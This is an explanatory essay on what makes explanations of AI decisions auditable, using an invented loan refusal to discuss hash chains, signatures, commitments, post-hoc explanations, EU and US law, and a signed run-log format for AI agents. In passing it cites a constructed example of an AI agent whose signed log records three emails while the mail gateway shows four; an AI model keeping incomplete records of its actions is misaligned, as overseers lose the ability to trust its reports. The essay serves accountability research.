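# What makes an explanation of an AI decision auditable

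## The decision, its explanation and the evidence behind it

Banks, employers and public authorities use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people. When a decision goes against someone, the organisation that runs the system usually gives a reason, and the person may doubt it. The explanation is auditable to the extent that an outsider can check it against evidence without relying on the organisation's word. Work on this problem draws on cryptography, which can show that nobody has altered a record, and on research into explaining machine-learning models, which examines whether a stated reason is the real one. These two issues are easy to confuse, because valid signatures on a record can make the statements in it look true.

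In an invented case, a woman asks a consumer lender for a loan. Her application, number 4711, shows a monthly income of 1,900 euros and three missed payments in the past year. The lender's AI system refuses the loan, and the lender writes to her that her income was too low. She does not believe this and complains to a regulator. The lender is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the decision system and holds its logs and signing keys. The regulator is a verifier, meaning someone who has to check the evidence without relying on the operator's word. A court, an auditor or the applicant herself could also be a verifier.

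The regulator asks for the file and receives an evidence package with four main parts:

- the letter, which contains the explanation;
- the decision record for application 4711: the inputs, the model and policy versions (credit model 3.2, lending policy 7), the output, the time and any step taken by a human;
- the log, in which the system enters events as they happen;
- a compliance report, in which the lender claims that its lending system as a whole meets the requirements that apply to it.

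*AuditWeave* (2026), a design for keeping evidence on AI-assisted work in audits and credit, says the regulator wants to know what evidence informed the decision and whether the organisation can prove that the record is intact. The loan file needs to be divided more finely than these two questions allow.

### Five questions about one refusal

Each item below is a separate version of the case, in which one thing has gone wrong and everything else is in order.

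1. Is the record unchanged? Three weeks after the refusal, an employee who fears a complaint opens the stored record and turns three missed payments into five. The model saw three, the letter gives the true reason, no event is missing and the refusal was lawful. The record is now false all the same.
2. Is the record complete? A loan officer looked at the refusal the same afternoon, thought about overturning it and let it stand. The software has no field for this, so the log holds no trace of her. Every entry that does exist is genuine.
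3. Did the stated model and policy run? The record names model 3.2, but an update had failed overnight and the server was still running 3.1, which refused the application for the same reason. Nobody tampered with the record afterwards. The label was wrong from the moment the software wrote it.
4. Did the stated reason produce the decision? The lender blames income, while in fact the missed payments sank the application. A lender may lawfully refuse on that ground, and the log is whole and genuine. The applicant, meanwhile, goes looking for a better-paid job when she should be setting up a direct debit.
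5. Was the decision lawful? The applicant also receives parental benefit, which policy 7 leaves out of monthly income. The lender applied the policy exactly as written, and by that count her income really was too low. A court then holds that the rule disadvantages mothers without good reason. The evidence is flawless, and it documents discrimination.

A good answer to one question therefore does not answer the others. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype that returns a signed receipt for each policy decision on a request to an AI system. Beshane acknowledges that the receipt does not prove that the model ran, that a signer can still leave out records it has not yet sealed into a batch, and that the receipt has no bearing on legal conformity. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the second question with a constructed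 example in which an AI agent's signed log passes every check and records three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account.

The questions still depend on each other somewhat. If anyone could have edited the record unnoticed, the regulator has little reliable evidence for answering the other four. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call integrity foundational for this reason in *Auditable Agents*. Only two of the approaches to AI agents they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

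### Who gives the explanation, and to whom

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish two settings in which people ask for explanations. When a company builds a skin-cancer tool together with the doctors who will use it, the setting is cooperative, because both want the most helpful explanation they can find. The parties in an adversarial setting want different things, and the paper's standard example is the refused loan.

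An AI decision and its explanation can involve four roles. The creator builds the system and uses it to decide. The decision subject is the person it decides about. The explanation provider supplies the reasons. The explanation recipient asks for them, and is either the decision subject or an outside examiner acting on the subject's behalf. For application 4711, the lender is both creator and explanation provider. It also wrote nearly every record in the package, which matters because, as Zhao argues, whether a record deserves trust depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

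The applicant wants a reason that she can contest, or act on before she applies again. The lender knows that whatever it writes may be used as evidence against it, so, according to Bordt and colleagues, it has an incentive to give reasons that nobody can contest. The regulator wants to know whether the lender applies the same lawful rule to all applicants, which a single letter cannot show. The lender may be honest, but the regulator cannot assume its good faith.

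### Hash, signature, commitment, post-hoc explanation

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. A toy version joins the application number (4711), the income (1,900 euros) and the number of missed payments (3) into 471119003, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, 91. If someone raises the income to 2,900 euros, the remainder becomes 3, and the mismatch reveals the edit. The toy can't stop a deliberate forger, because 471119100 also leaves 91, so an income of 1,910 euros with no missed payments would pass for the original. Real hash functions make such forgeries impractical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls its hash algorithms secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that fits a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. Any change to the data will almost certainly change the hash.

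Even a secure hash helps only if the regulator got it from a source the lender cannot alter, because a lender that edits the record can quickly compute a new hash for the edited version.

A digital signature ties the data to the holder of a key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, it assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes the mechanism: the signatory generates the signature with a private key, and others can then verify it. They do so with a matching public key. The toy fingerprint can carry an example. Say the lender keeps the number 107 secret and publishes the numbers 3 and 187. To sign 91, it raises 91 to the power 107, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder:

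91¹⁰⁷ mod 187 = 141.

The regulator raises the signature, 141, to the published power 3 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 187:

141³ mod 187 = 91.

That matches the fingerprint of the record, so the signature is valid. With numbers this small, anyone could find 107 by trial and error, but real keys of this type have hundreds of digits.

The regulator must also get the public key from a source other than the package, since a forger could enclose his own key. Even then, a valid signature is no evidence that the contents are true. If the lender had entered five missed payments on the day of the refusal and signed that, the check would still have succeeded. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes signed evidence items that bind together an event, its inputs and outputs, the computing environment and a link to other items,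 and proves that an attacker without the signing key cannot forge one. Kao summarizes the guarantee as "valid evidence can only originate from honest executions", but the proof does not cover the loan case, because the lender has the signing key.

A commitment lets someone fix a piece of data now and disclose it later. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares it to a sealed document held by a third party. In January, the lender adds a long random number to the text of policy 7, hashes the two together and publishes the result. In April, it refuses application 4711. In the autumn, the lender gives the regulator the policy and the random number (the opening key), and the regulator recomputes the hash. If it matches the published value, the regulator has the same policy text that the lender hashed in January.

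The random number keeps the contents secret in the meantime. If a policy were a single sentence setting a minimum income in whole euros, and the lender hashed it without the random number, a competitor could hash the same sentence with every amount up to 10,000 until one matched the lender's hash. Beshane warns of the same problem with any easily guessed value.

Commitments also have limits. The lender may publish a value that it can never open, or destroy the key. Kroll and colleagues note that the regulator would then know that the lender had misbehaved but not how, and might have to punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing file. Even a successful opening proves only that the policy existed in January, and doesn't by itself show that the lender used it on application 4711.

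A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. It may take the form of an attribution ("the low income counted most") or of a counterfactual ("with a higher income you would have received the loan"). Suppose for a moment that the lender's model were nothing more than this:

score = income / 100 − 3 × missed payments, with approval at 15 or above.

Application 4711 scores 19 − 9 = 10. The lender would have approved it with 500 euros more income, which would have raised the score to 15, or with one missed payment instead of three, which would have raised it to 16. Both counterfactuals are true, but if the payment data came from a source with a history of errors, the lender has a motive to send only the one about income.

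Real models give a provider far more choice of explanation than the two-term formula above. Using a German credit dataset with 20 features per applicant, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual under a common type of black-box model. On another dataset, they applied four explanation methods to the same prediction and got markedly different accounts of which features mattered. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot do what the law expects of them in adversarial settings, because the provider can choose among many defensible accounts and nobody can show that the choice was wrong. This conclusion concerns complicated models. A lender that used the two-term formula could publish it, and the applicant could calculate the result herself.

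### Secure logs and accountable algorithms

Part of the lender problem predates the present concern with AI. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) wanted a log that would remain trustworthy after an attacker had captured the machine that keeps it. Their conference paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* also describes the method. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer. It uses the key to authenticate the first entry, hashes the key to obtain the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot reverse the hash to get the earlier keys, so he cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log.

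Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover the attacker can make the machine write whatever he wants, and that cryptography cannot stop him from deleting entries. It can expose the deletion only if the machine reconnects to the trusted computer. Among the uses they list is a computer controlled by someone only marginally trusted, who may want to "rewrite history". The lender is a similar but harder case because it controls the machine from the first entry onwards. It can enter a falsehood at the outset or keep copies of the keys that the method requires it to erase.

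Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, began with the rule and not with the log. The usual demand at the time was for operators to disclose their source code. They objected that disclosure can expose trade secrets and private data and help people to game the system, and that it leaves a basic doubt standing: was the disclosed rule the one used in my case? What they wanted operators to be able to prove they called procedural regularity, which comes down to four conditions:

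- the operator used the same policy for every decision;
- it fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the decisions would concern;
- anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision;
- no interested party controls any random input.

Under this proposal, operators publish a cryptographic commitment to the policy in advance, and commitments to the inputs and outcomes as they make decisions. They then prove mathematically that the three are consistent, without revealing any of them.

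One example is the US visa lottery, which offers residence visas to 50,000 people each year. The software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same result. Some applicants suspected that the government picked the winners, which could expose winners to reprisals as supposed collaborators. Even an honest operator could not prove that a draw was fair, so operators as well as applicants have reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

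Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. The rule on parental benefit would satisfy all four conditions. In a reply to them, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code.

With a protected log and a set of commitments, the regulator might establish that nobody has changed the record since April, that the policy dates from January, and that it produces a refusal for an income of 1,900 euros and three missed payments. But under the two-term formula, these findings would be equally consistent with a letter that gives income as the reason and one that gives the missed payments.

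## What regulators and affected people can demand

Unless the law prevents it, the lender will send whichever letter suits it, the one about income or the one about missed payments. If the lender and the applicant are both in the European Union (EU), her first claim comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone has made a significant decision about them. Lawyers long disagreed over whether those words create a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court settled the question in February 2025, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

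### The ten-euro contract

In the case behind the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court instead, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what she already had.

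The information D&B had already sent her was inconsistent with the refusal. It included a score and a statement that D&B had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it indicated that her credit standing was very good. But the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

In October 2019, an Austrian federal court held that D&B had infringed the GDPR. D&B gave CK nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so on the ground that the company had already told her enough. CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out exactly what D&B owed her, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

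- the personal data that D&B had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

With these, CK could recalculate her own score. But a company could also invent a formula afterwards that fits one customer. The expert therefore wanted D&B to add a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, because an invented formula would have to fit all of those as well.

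The Vienna court thought no one could verify D&B's account with anything less. It asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can check whether it is accurate, that is, whether the decision was really based on it. Otherwise, it pointed out, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result in their own case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is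 a counterfactual explanation. If the Vienna court found that the actual profiling and the "equal weighting" result differed, D&B had to explain the difference.

The judgment gives CK much less help with verification. The Court replied that another part of Article 15 lets people check whether their personal data are correct, which did not quite answer the Vienna court's question. D&B could hold CK's correct date of birth and address and still misdescribe what it did with them, just as the lender in the loan case can have the right income and number of missed payments but give the wrong one as the reason for its decision. The explanation has to be true, but the judgment doesn't give its recipient a way to test it. The Vienna expert wanted the formula for checking, but the formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, so a company that supplies only what a lay reader can follow may supply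 nothing that an expert could verify.

An authority or court is better placed than the affected person to check an explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes a law like Austria's, which as a rule denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority could use this closed disclosure to check the company's account independently, but the Court of Justice's answer covers only the weighing of interests. Still, an authority that has received the formula and the comparison scores can recalculate the scores, and it is separately entitled under Article 58 of the GDPR to all the information it needs for its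 tasks.

The right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If the lender argued that a human made the decision, citing the loan officer whose review never reached the log, the applicant's claim to an explanation would depend on a review that the log gives no evidence for or against.

The 2026 reform of EU AI law did not alter these provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but does not amend the GDPR. It was part of a wider package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR that would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, and would make it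 easier for them to justify fully automated decisions about contracts. A loan applicant who wants an explanation in order to sue might then have to defend her motives. Parliament and Council must agree on that proposal separately from the AI reform.

### Documents, logs and access under the AI Act

The GDPR protects the person whose data a company processes, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system and imposes the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists these uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that built credit model 3.2 itself is both, while one that bought it from a software company is normally only the deployer.

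| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Technical documentation, written before the system goes on the market and kept up to date | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Provider, to deployer | Instructions for use, including, where applicable, information that helps to explain outputs and to collect and read the logs | 2 December 2027 |
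| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 21 | Provider, to authorities | On a reasoned request, documents that demonstrate conformity, and access to the logs under its control | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, human oversight, keeping the logs under its control for at least six months, telling people that the system is used in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
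| 74 | Provider, to market surveillance authorities | Access to documentation and data sets, and to source code as a last resort | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer, to the affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with the doubts discussed below |

The technical documentation has to cover the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the tests, including reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A regulator could use it to learn how model 3.2 is supposed to work, but not what happened to application 4711. Smaller companies may submit it in a simplified form. The Omnibus extends this relief to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to 150 million euros.

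The logs matter more for a single decision. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, and letting deployers watch over its operation. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must contain the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit models, so it does not expressly require the log entry on application 4711 to name the model version, the inputs or the reasons.

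Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident format either, and it doesn't mention signatures or hash chains, in which each record contains the hash of the one before. Its wording does not rule out a plain text file that the lender's administrator can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs, but the employee who changed three missed payments to five worked for the lender and may have had all the permissions she needed to make the change.

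The minimum retention period is also short, at six months. If the lender refuses application 4711 in April and the regulator asks for the log in November, that period has already ended. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, went out as a draft in 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also have a draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A draft doesn't give companies that presumption or give regulators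 a ground to reject an editable log. Even a finished standard would be voluntary. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late.

Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, have wide formal rights of access. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, remotely where appropriate. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A bank's market surveillance authority is normally its financial supervisor.

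Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating the treatment of mothers would have to request material through the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The equality body keeps any direct powers it has under other laws. This process requires an appointed authority, and the Future of Privacy Forum found after the Omnibus that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

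The strongest powers belong to the Commission's AI Office. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system and preserve data. Companies can also face fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose AI model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. They do not cover an ordinary lender's scoring model.

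### Has Article 86 begun to apply?

Article 86 is the only provision in the table that the refused applicant can invoke herself. It requires the deployer to give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (wording reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

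Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties in Articles 11 to 26 now start later. The Omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to begin. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11 to 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the Omnibus does not postpone that chapter, so the Act's general starting date still applies. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual, gave the same date before the reform.

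So Article 86 formally applies, but the applicant may not be able to use it against the lender. It covers only decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed. One could argue that the reference to the annex is clear enough without that rule.

Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. As amended, it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed date of 2 December 2027, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date onwards. The Act counts deployers as "operators", and model 3.2 is already in service. Read literally, the provision frees the lender from Article 86 until it significantly changes the model's design after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)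 In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that the grace period lets companies keep selling and using existing models without new obligations or certification. A court might conclude that it concerns product rules and was never meant to delay a refused applicant's right to an explanation. Until one does, she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

Under the literal reading, the lender's version history also matters legally. If the lender replaces model 3.2 in 2028 and calls the new one a minor update, someone must be able to compare the two designs before accepting that Article 86 still does not apply.

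Even after 2027, Article 86 will apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the GDPR may therefore limit the article's practical effect. Its main addition is to cover decisions in which people take part. It requires only that the decision be based on the system's output, so a loan applicant keeps the right even if a loan officer approves the machine's refusal. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations that campaigned for the article, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 itself does not contain the GDPR judgment's phrase "actually applied".

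### Principal reasons in US credit law

For decades, US law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the creditor must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she did not meet the creditor's internal standards or failed to reach the required score is not enough.

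The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason for the refusal. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even when the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

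The commentary does not require creditors to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and it states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. Creditors may also choose how to identify the principal reasons. Two accepted methods select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

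The earlier two-term formula for the lender's model illustrates the effect this freedom can have. It gave one point per 100 euros of monthly income and subtracted three points for each missed payment. The averages below are invented.

| | Points from income | Points from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Application 4711 | 19 | −9 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 21 | −6 |
| Applicant's shortfall against them | 2 | **3** |
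| Average of all applicants | 26 | −3 |
| Applicant's shortfall against them | **7** | 6 |

Her missed payments are the main reason if the lender compares her with applicants who only just passed, but her income is the main reason if it compares her with all applicants. The lender can give either answer without lying or changing the model, and the commentary allows both methods. If there were only two factors, the lender could name both. But when there are dozens of factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of method can determine whether a factor appears in the letter at all.

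The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. In 2022, it stated that a creditor cannot excuse missing or vague reasons by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. It added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023, it warned creditors against picking the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form. If a creditor's algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, the creditor would probably break the law by telling her that her income is insufficient.

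A circular explains how the bureau reads a rule, and the bureau can withdraw it without the public procedure required to amend the regulation. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. A lender would gain little from the loss of these two circulars, however, because the regulation and its official commentary already require specific and accurate reasons.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

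These laws could be read as requiring only that the applicant understand what the lender tells her. The GDPR requires plain language, and the Court of Justice accepted that a company need not disclose its full algorithm and can describe the rationale or criteria behind a decision in simple terms. Regulation B lets the creditor write "length of residence" without further explanation. Any short account of a complex model leaves things out, and a lender could claim that a neat post-hoc summary is all the law requires.

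The telephone case is hard to reconcile with that reading. "We gave your data equal weight" is short and easy to understand, so if intelligibility were enough, D&B would have had little left to explain. The judges required it to explain the profiling that had actually taken place. The US commentary also uses the word "actually", and it prohibits creditors from leaving out a principal reason. A letter that blames the applicant's income when her missed payments caused the refusal is therefore unlawful in both the EU and the US, however clearly the lender writes it.

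The laws do not require much detail. The Court of Justice requires that CK be able to understand which of her data D&B used, so a lender that never mentions the missed payments would struggle to comply. But the judgment does not require the company to rank the factors or to choose the most useful of many true counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues' objection to post-hoc explanations therefore still applies to complicated models. The laws exclude false explanations, and the US commentary also excludes some incomplete ones, but none of them requires the lender to attach evidence that would let the applicant recognise a false explanation.

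### Who must explain and who has the evidence

CK never had a contract with D&B. The phone company refused her, but D&B held the data about her, the formula and the other customers' scores. She could still bring her claim against D&B because the Court of Justice had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The GDPR can therefore require the company that has the evidence to provide the explanation.

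Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer. In CK's case, that would have been the phone company, which may have received only a rating. Regulation B likewise requires the creditor to give reasons even if another company built the scoring system. A lender that bought model 3.2 has the application, the policy and the letter, while the software company has the technical documentation and the training data. If the model runs on the software company's servers, that company may also have the logs.

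The lender then depends on what its supplier is willing to give it. Article 13 requires instructions for use, but these must include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". Under Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Most suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt. The article has no matching clause for a deployer that has to answer a refused applicant, so the lender has to negotiate one before it signs the purchase contract. Otherwise it may have to repeat the supplier's explanation without being able to check it.

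The regulator has a similar problem with the logs. Articles 19 and 26 require each company to keep the logs it controls, and Article 21 requires the provider to give authorities access only to the logs under its control. If the lender and the software company each say the other controls the logs, the regulator first has to study their contract. It may have to approach both companies, and perhaps a cloud company too, to get the full history of application 4711.

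Having to ask several companies can help the regulator, though. In the version of the loan case where the update failed, the lender's record lists the wrong model. If the software company ran the server and kept its own log, the two records would differ, and the regulator would find the error by comparing them. A lender that runs everything itself can hand over documents that all match because the same wrong label was copied into each one.

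## Signed envelopes and hash chains

Although the AI Act does not require it, the lender could keep its log in a format that exposes later edits. Several engineers have proposed such formats, which protect a record's integrity and its origin. A record has integrity if its data have not changed since someone sealed them, and a known origin if the regulator can tell whose private key signed it. A record can have one without the other. For example, if the regulator copied the log in April and the lender's copy is identical in November, the data have integrity, but the regulator may still not know who wrote them.

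Neither property makes a record true, and an unsigned printout that anyone could have typed may be accurate.

### One file for one run

*RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026) describes one such format field by field. RER stands for Run Envelope Runtime, and each file (an "artifact") records a single run of an AI system. Cardillo had AI agents in mind, which call models and other software tools on their own, but a loan refusal fits the same structure. She begins by observing that the operator of such a system owns the log, the storage and the key, so nothing in this arrangement gives outsiders a reason to believe the operator's account.

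The format is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Cardillo submitted this one as an individual in June 2026, and it expires on 14 December 2026. She has not yet asked for an official file type because too few organisations have used the format. It is useful here as a clear design, but there is little experience to show how well it works.

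An RER file has three main parts:

- The envelope lists what the run may do: which models and tools it may use and, if the operator wants limits, how many steps it may take and how much it may spend. The operator's software signs the envelope at the start. For application 4711, it might allow only credit model 3.2 and a query to a credit agency.
- The event log has an entry for the start of the run, each call to a model or tool, each response, each policy decision and the end of the run.
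- The header contains the hash of the envelope, the hash of the last event (the "log head"), an identifier for the run and a description of the software that produced the file. That software, the runtime, signs the header, which is how a single signature covers both the envelope and the log.

Slightly shortened, the first event for application 4711 could look like this:

```
{
  "step_index": 0,
  "event_type": "rer.run.started",
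  "parent_event_hash": null,
  "timestamp": "2026-04-14T09:12:03.000Z",
  "payload": { "application": 4711, "income": 1900, "missed_payments": 3 },
  "payload_hash": "...",
  "event_hash": "..."
}
```

An event's content is in its payload. The runtime hashes the payload and records the result as the payload hash. It then creates the event hash by hashing the payload hash together with the step number, the event type, the time, the format version and the previous event's hash.

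The file uses JSON, a text format in which each value has a name. JSON causes a problem for hashing, because two programs can write the same data in different ways:

```
{"income": 1900, "missed_payments": 3}
{"missed_payments":3,"income":1900.0}
```

Both lines describe the same applicant, but their characters differ, so their hashes do too. A record nobody had tampered with could fail a check merely because another program had opened and resaved it. The draft therefore requires canonical JSON, following the published rules in RFC 8785. Before hashing, the software sorts the names, removes spaces outside text values and writes every number in one prescribed way. Both lines then become `{"income":1900,"missed_payments":3}`.

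These rules standardise only how an envelope is written, so listing the same two permitted models in the opposite order changes its hash, although the permissions are identical. An empty field also gives a different hash from a missing one.

### A chain of three events

The event log is a hash chain, which follows this rule:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the record of event i, h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous event, || joins the two, and H is the hash function. In an RER file, the field `parent_event_hash` holds the previous event's hash and is empty in the first event.

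The toy hash from the loan example, which divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, is enough to build a chain. Event 1 contains the application data. Event 2 contains the model version (3.2) and its score (10). Event 3 contains the policy version (7), the result (0 for a refusal) and a code for the reason (1 for low income).

| Event | Record | Joined to the previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
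| 1. Run starts with application 4711 | 471119003 | 471119003 | 91 |
| 2. Model returns a score | 3210 | 913210 | 52 |
| 3. Run ends with a refusal | 701 | 52701 | 30 |

The log head is 30. The lender signs it with its toy private key, 107:

30¹⁰⁷ mod 187 = 123.

The regulator checks the signature with the public numbers 3 and 187:

123³ mod 187 = 30.

(In a real RER file, the lender would sign the whole header, of which the log head is one part.)

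The toy example also shows why the real format, canonical JSON, names each value. Without names, the digits 471119003 could equally describe application 47111, with an income of 900 euros and three missed payments.

Three weeks later, an employee lowers the income in event 1 from 1,900 to 1,400 euros to make the refusal look better justified. The first record becomes 471114003, and its hash changes from 91 to 38. The unchanged second record, now joined to 38, hashes to 60 instead of 52. The third hashes to 76 instead of 30, so the log head no longer matches the signature.

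A careful employee would try to repair the file. Under the draft's rules, each repair leads to another mismatch:

1. She changes only the income. The payload no longer matches its payload hash.
2. She replaces the payload hash. Event 1 no longer matches its event hash.
3. She replaces that hash too. Event 2 still contains the old hash of event 1.
4. She recalculates events 2 and 3. The chain is now consistent, but its last hash differs from the log head in the header.
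5. She replaces the log head. The runtime signature is now invalid, because the lender signed a different header.
6. She signs the new header with the lender's private key. Every check succeeds.

An employee without the key has to stop at step 5. The lender itself has the key, so it can complete step 6 at any time, and the regulator will notice only if someone outside the lender kept the old log head. Cardillo writes that once a record is sealed, its integrity does not depend on trust in the operator. That is true of the file the lender sealed in April, but it does not show that the regulator receives the same file in November.

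If the lender signed each event separately, without a chain, someone could delete event 2 and the signatures on events 1 and 3 would still be valid. The chain links each event to its neighbours in a fixed order, and one signature at the end covers them all.

### The seven checks

Under the draft, the software that verifies a file must run all seven checks, even if one fails. The regulator gets a separate result for each, which helps it tell a changed payload from a missing event.

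| Check | What the software compares | What someone might have done to the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema | The file's structure with the published format | Removed a required field, or combined parts from two versions of the format |
| 2. Envelope hash | A new hash of the envelope with the one in the header | Added model 3.1 to the permitted models after the run |
| 3. Envelope signature | The envelope with its signature and the lender's public key | Added model 3.1 and corrected the hash as well, but without the private key |
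| 4. Event chain | Each event with its own hash, and each link with the hash before it | Swapped two events, changed a time or removed event 2 |
| 5. Log head | The last event's hash with the log head in the header | Cut off event 3, which contains the refusal |
| 6. Runtime signature | The header with its signature and the lender's public key | Edited an event and recalculated the whole chain |
| 7. Payload hashes | Each payload with its payload hash | Changed the income from 1,900 to 1,400 euros and nothing else |

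An attack often causes several checks to fail. Cardillo gives the example of removing the last event from a log of two. The chain check still succeeds because the remaining event is consistent with itself, but the log-head check and the runtime signature check both fail.

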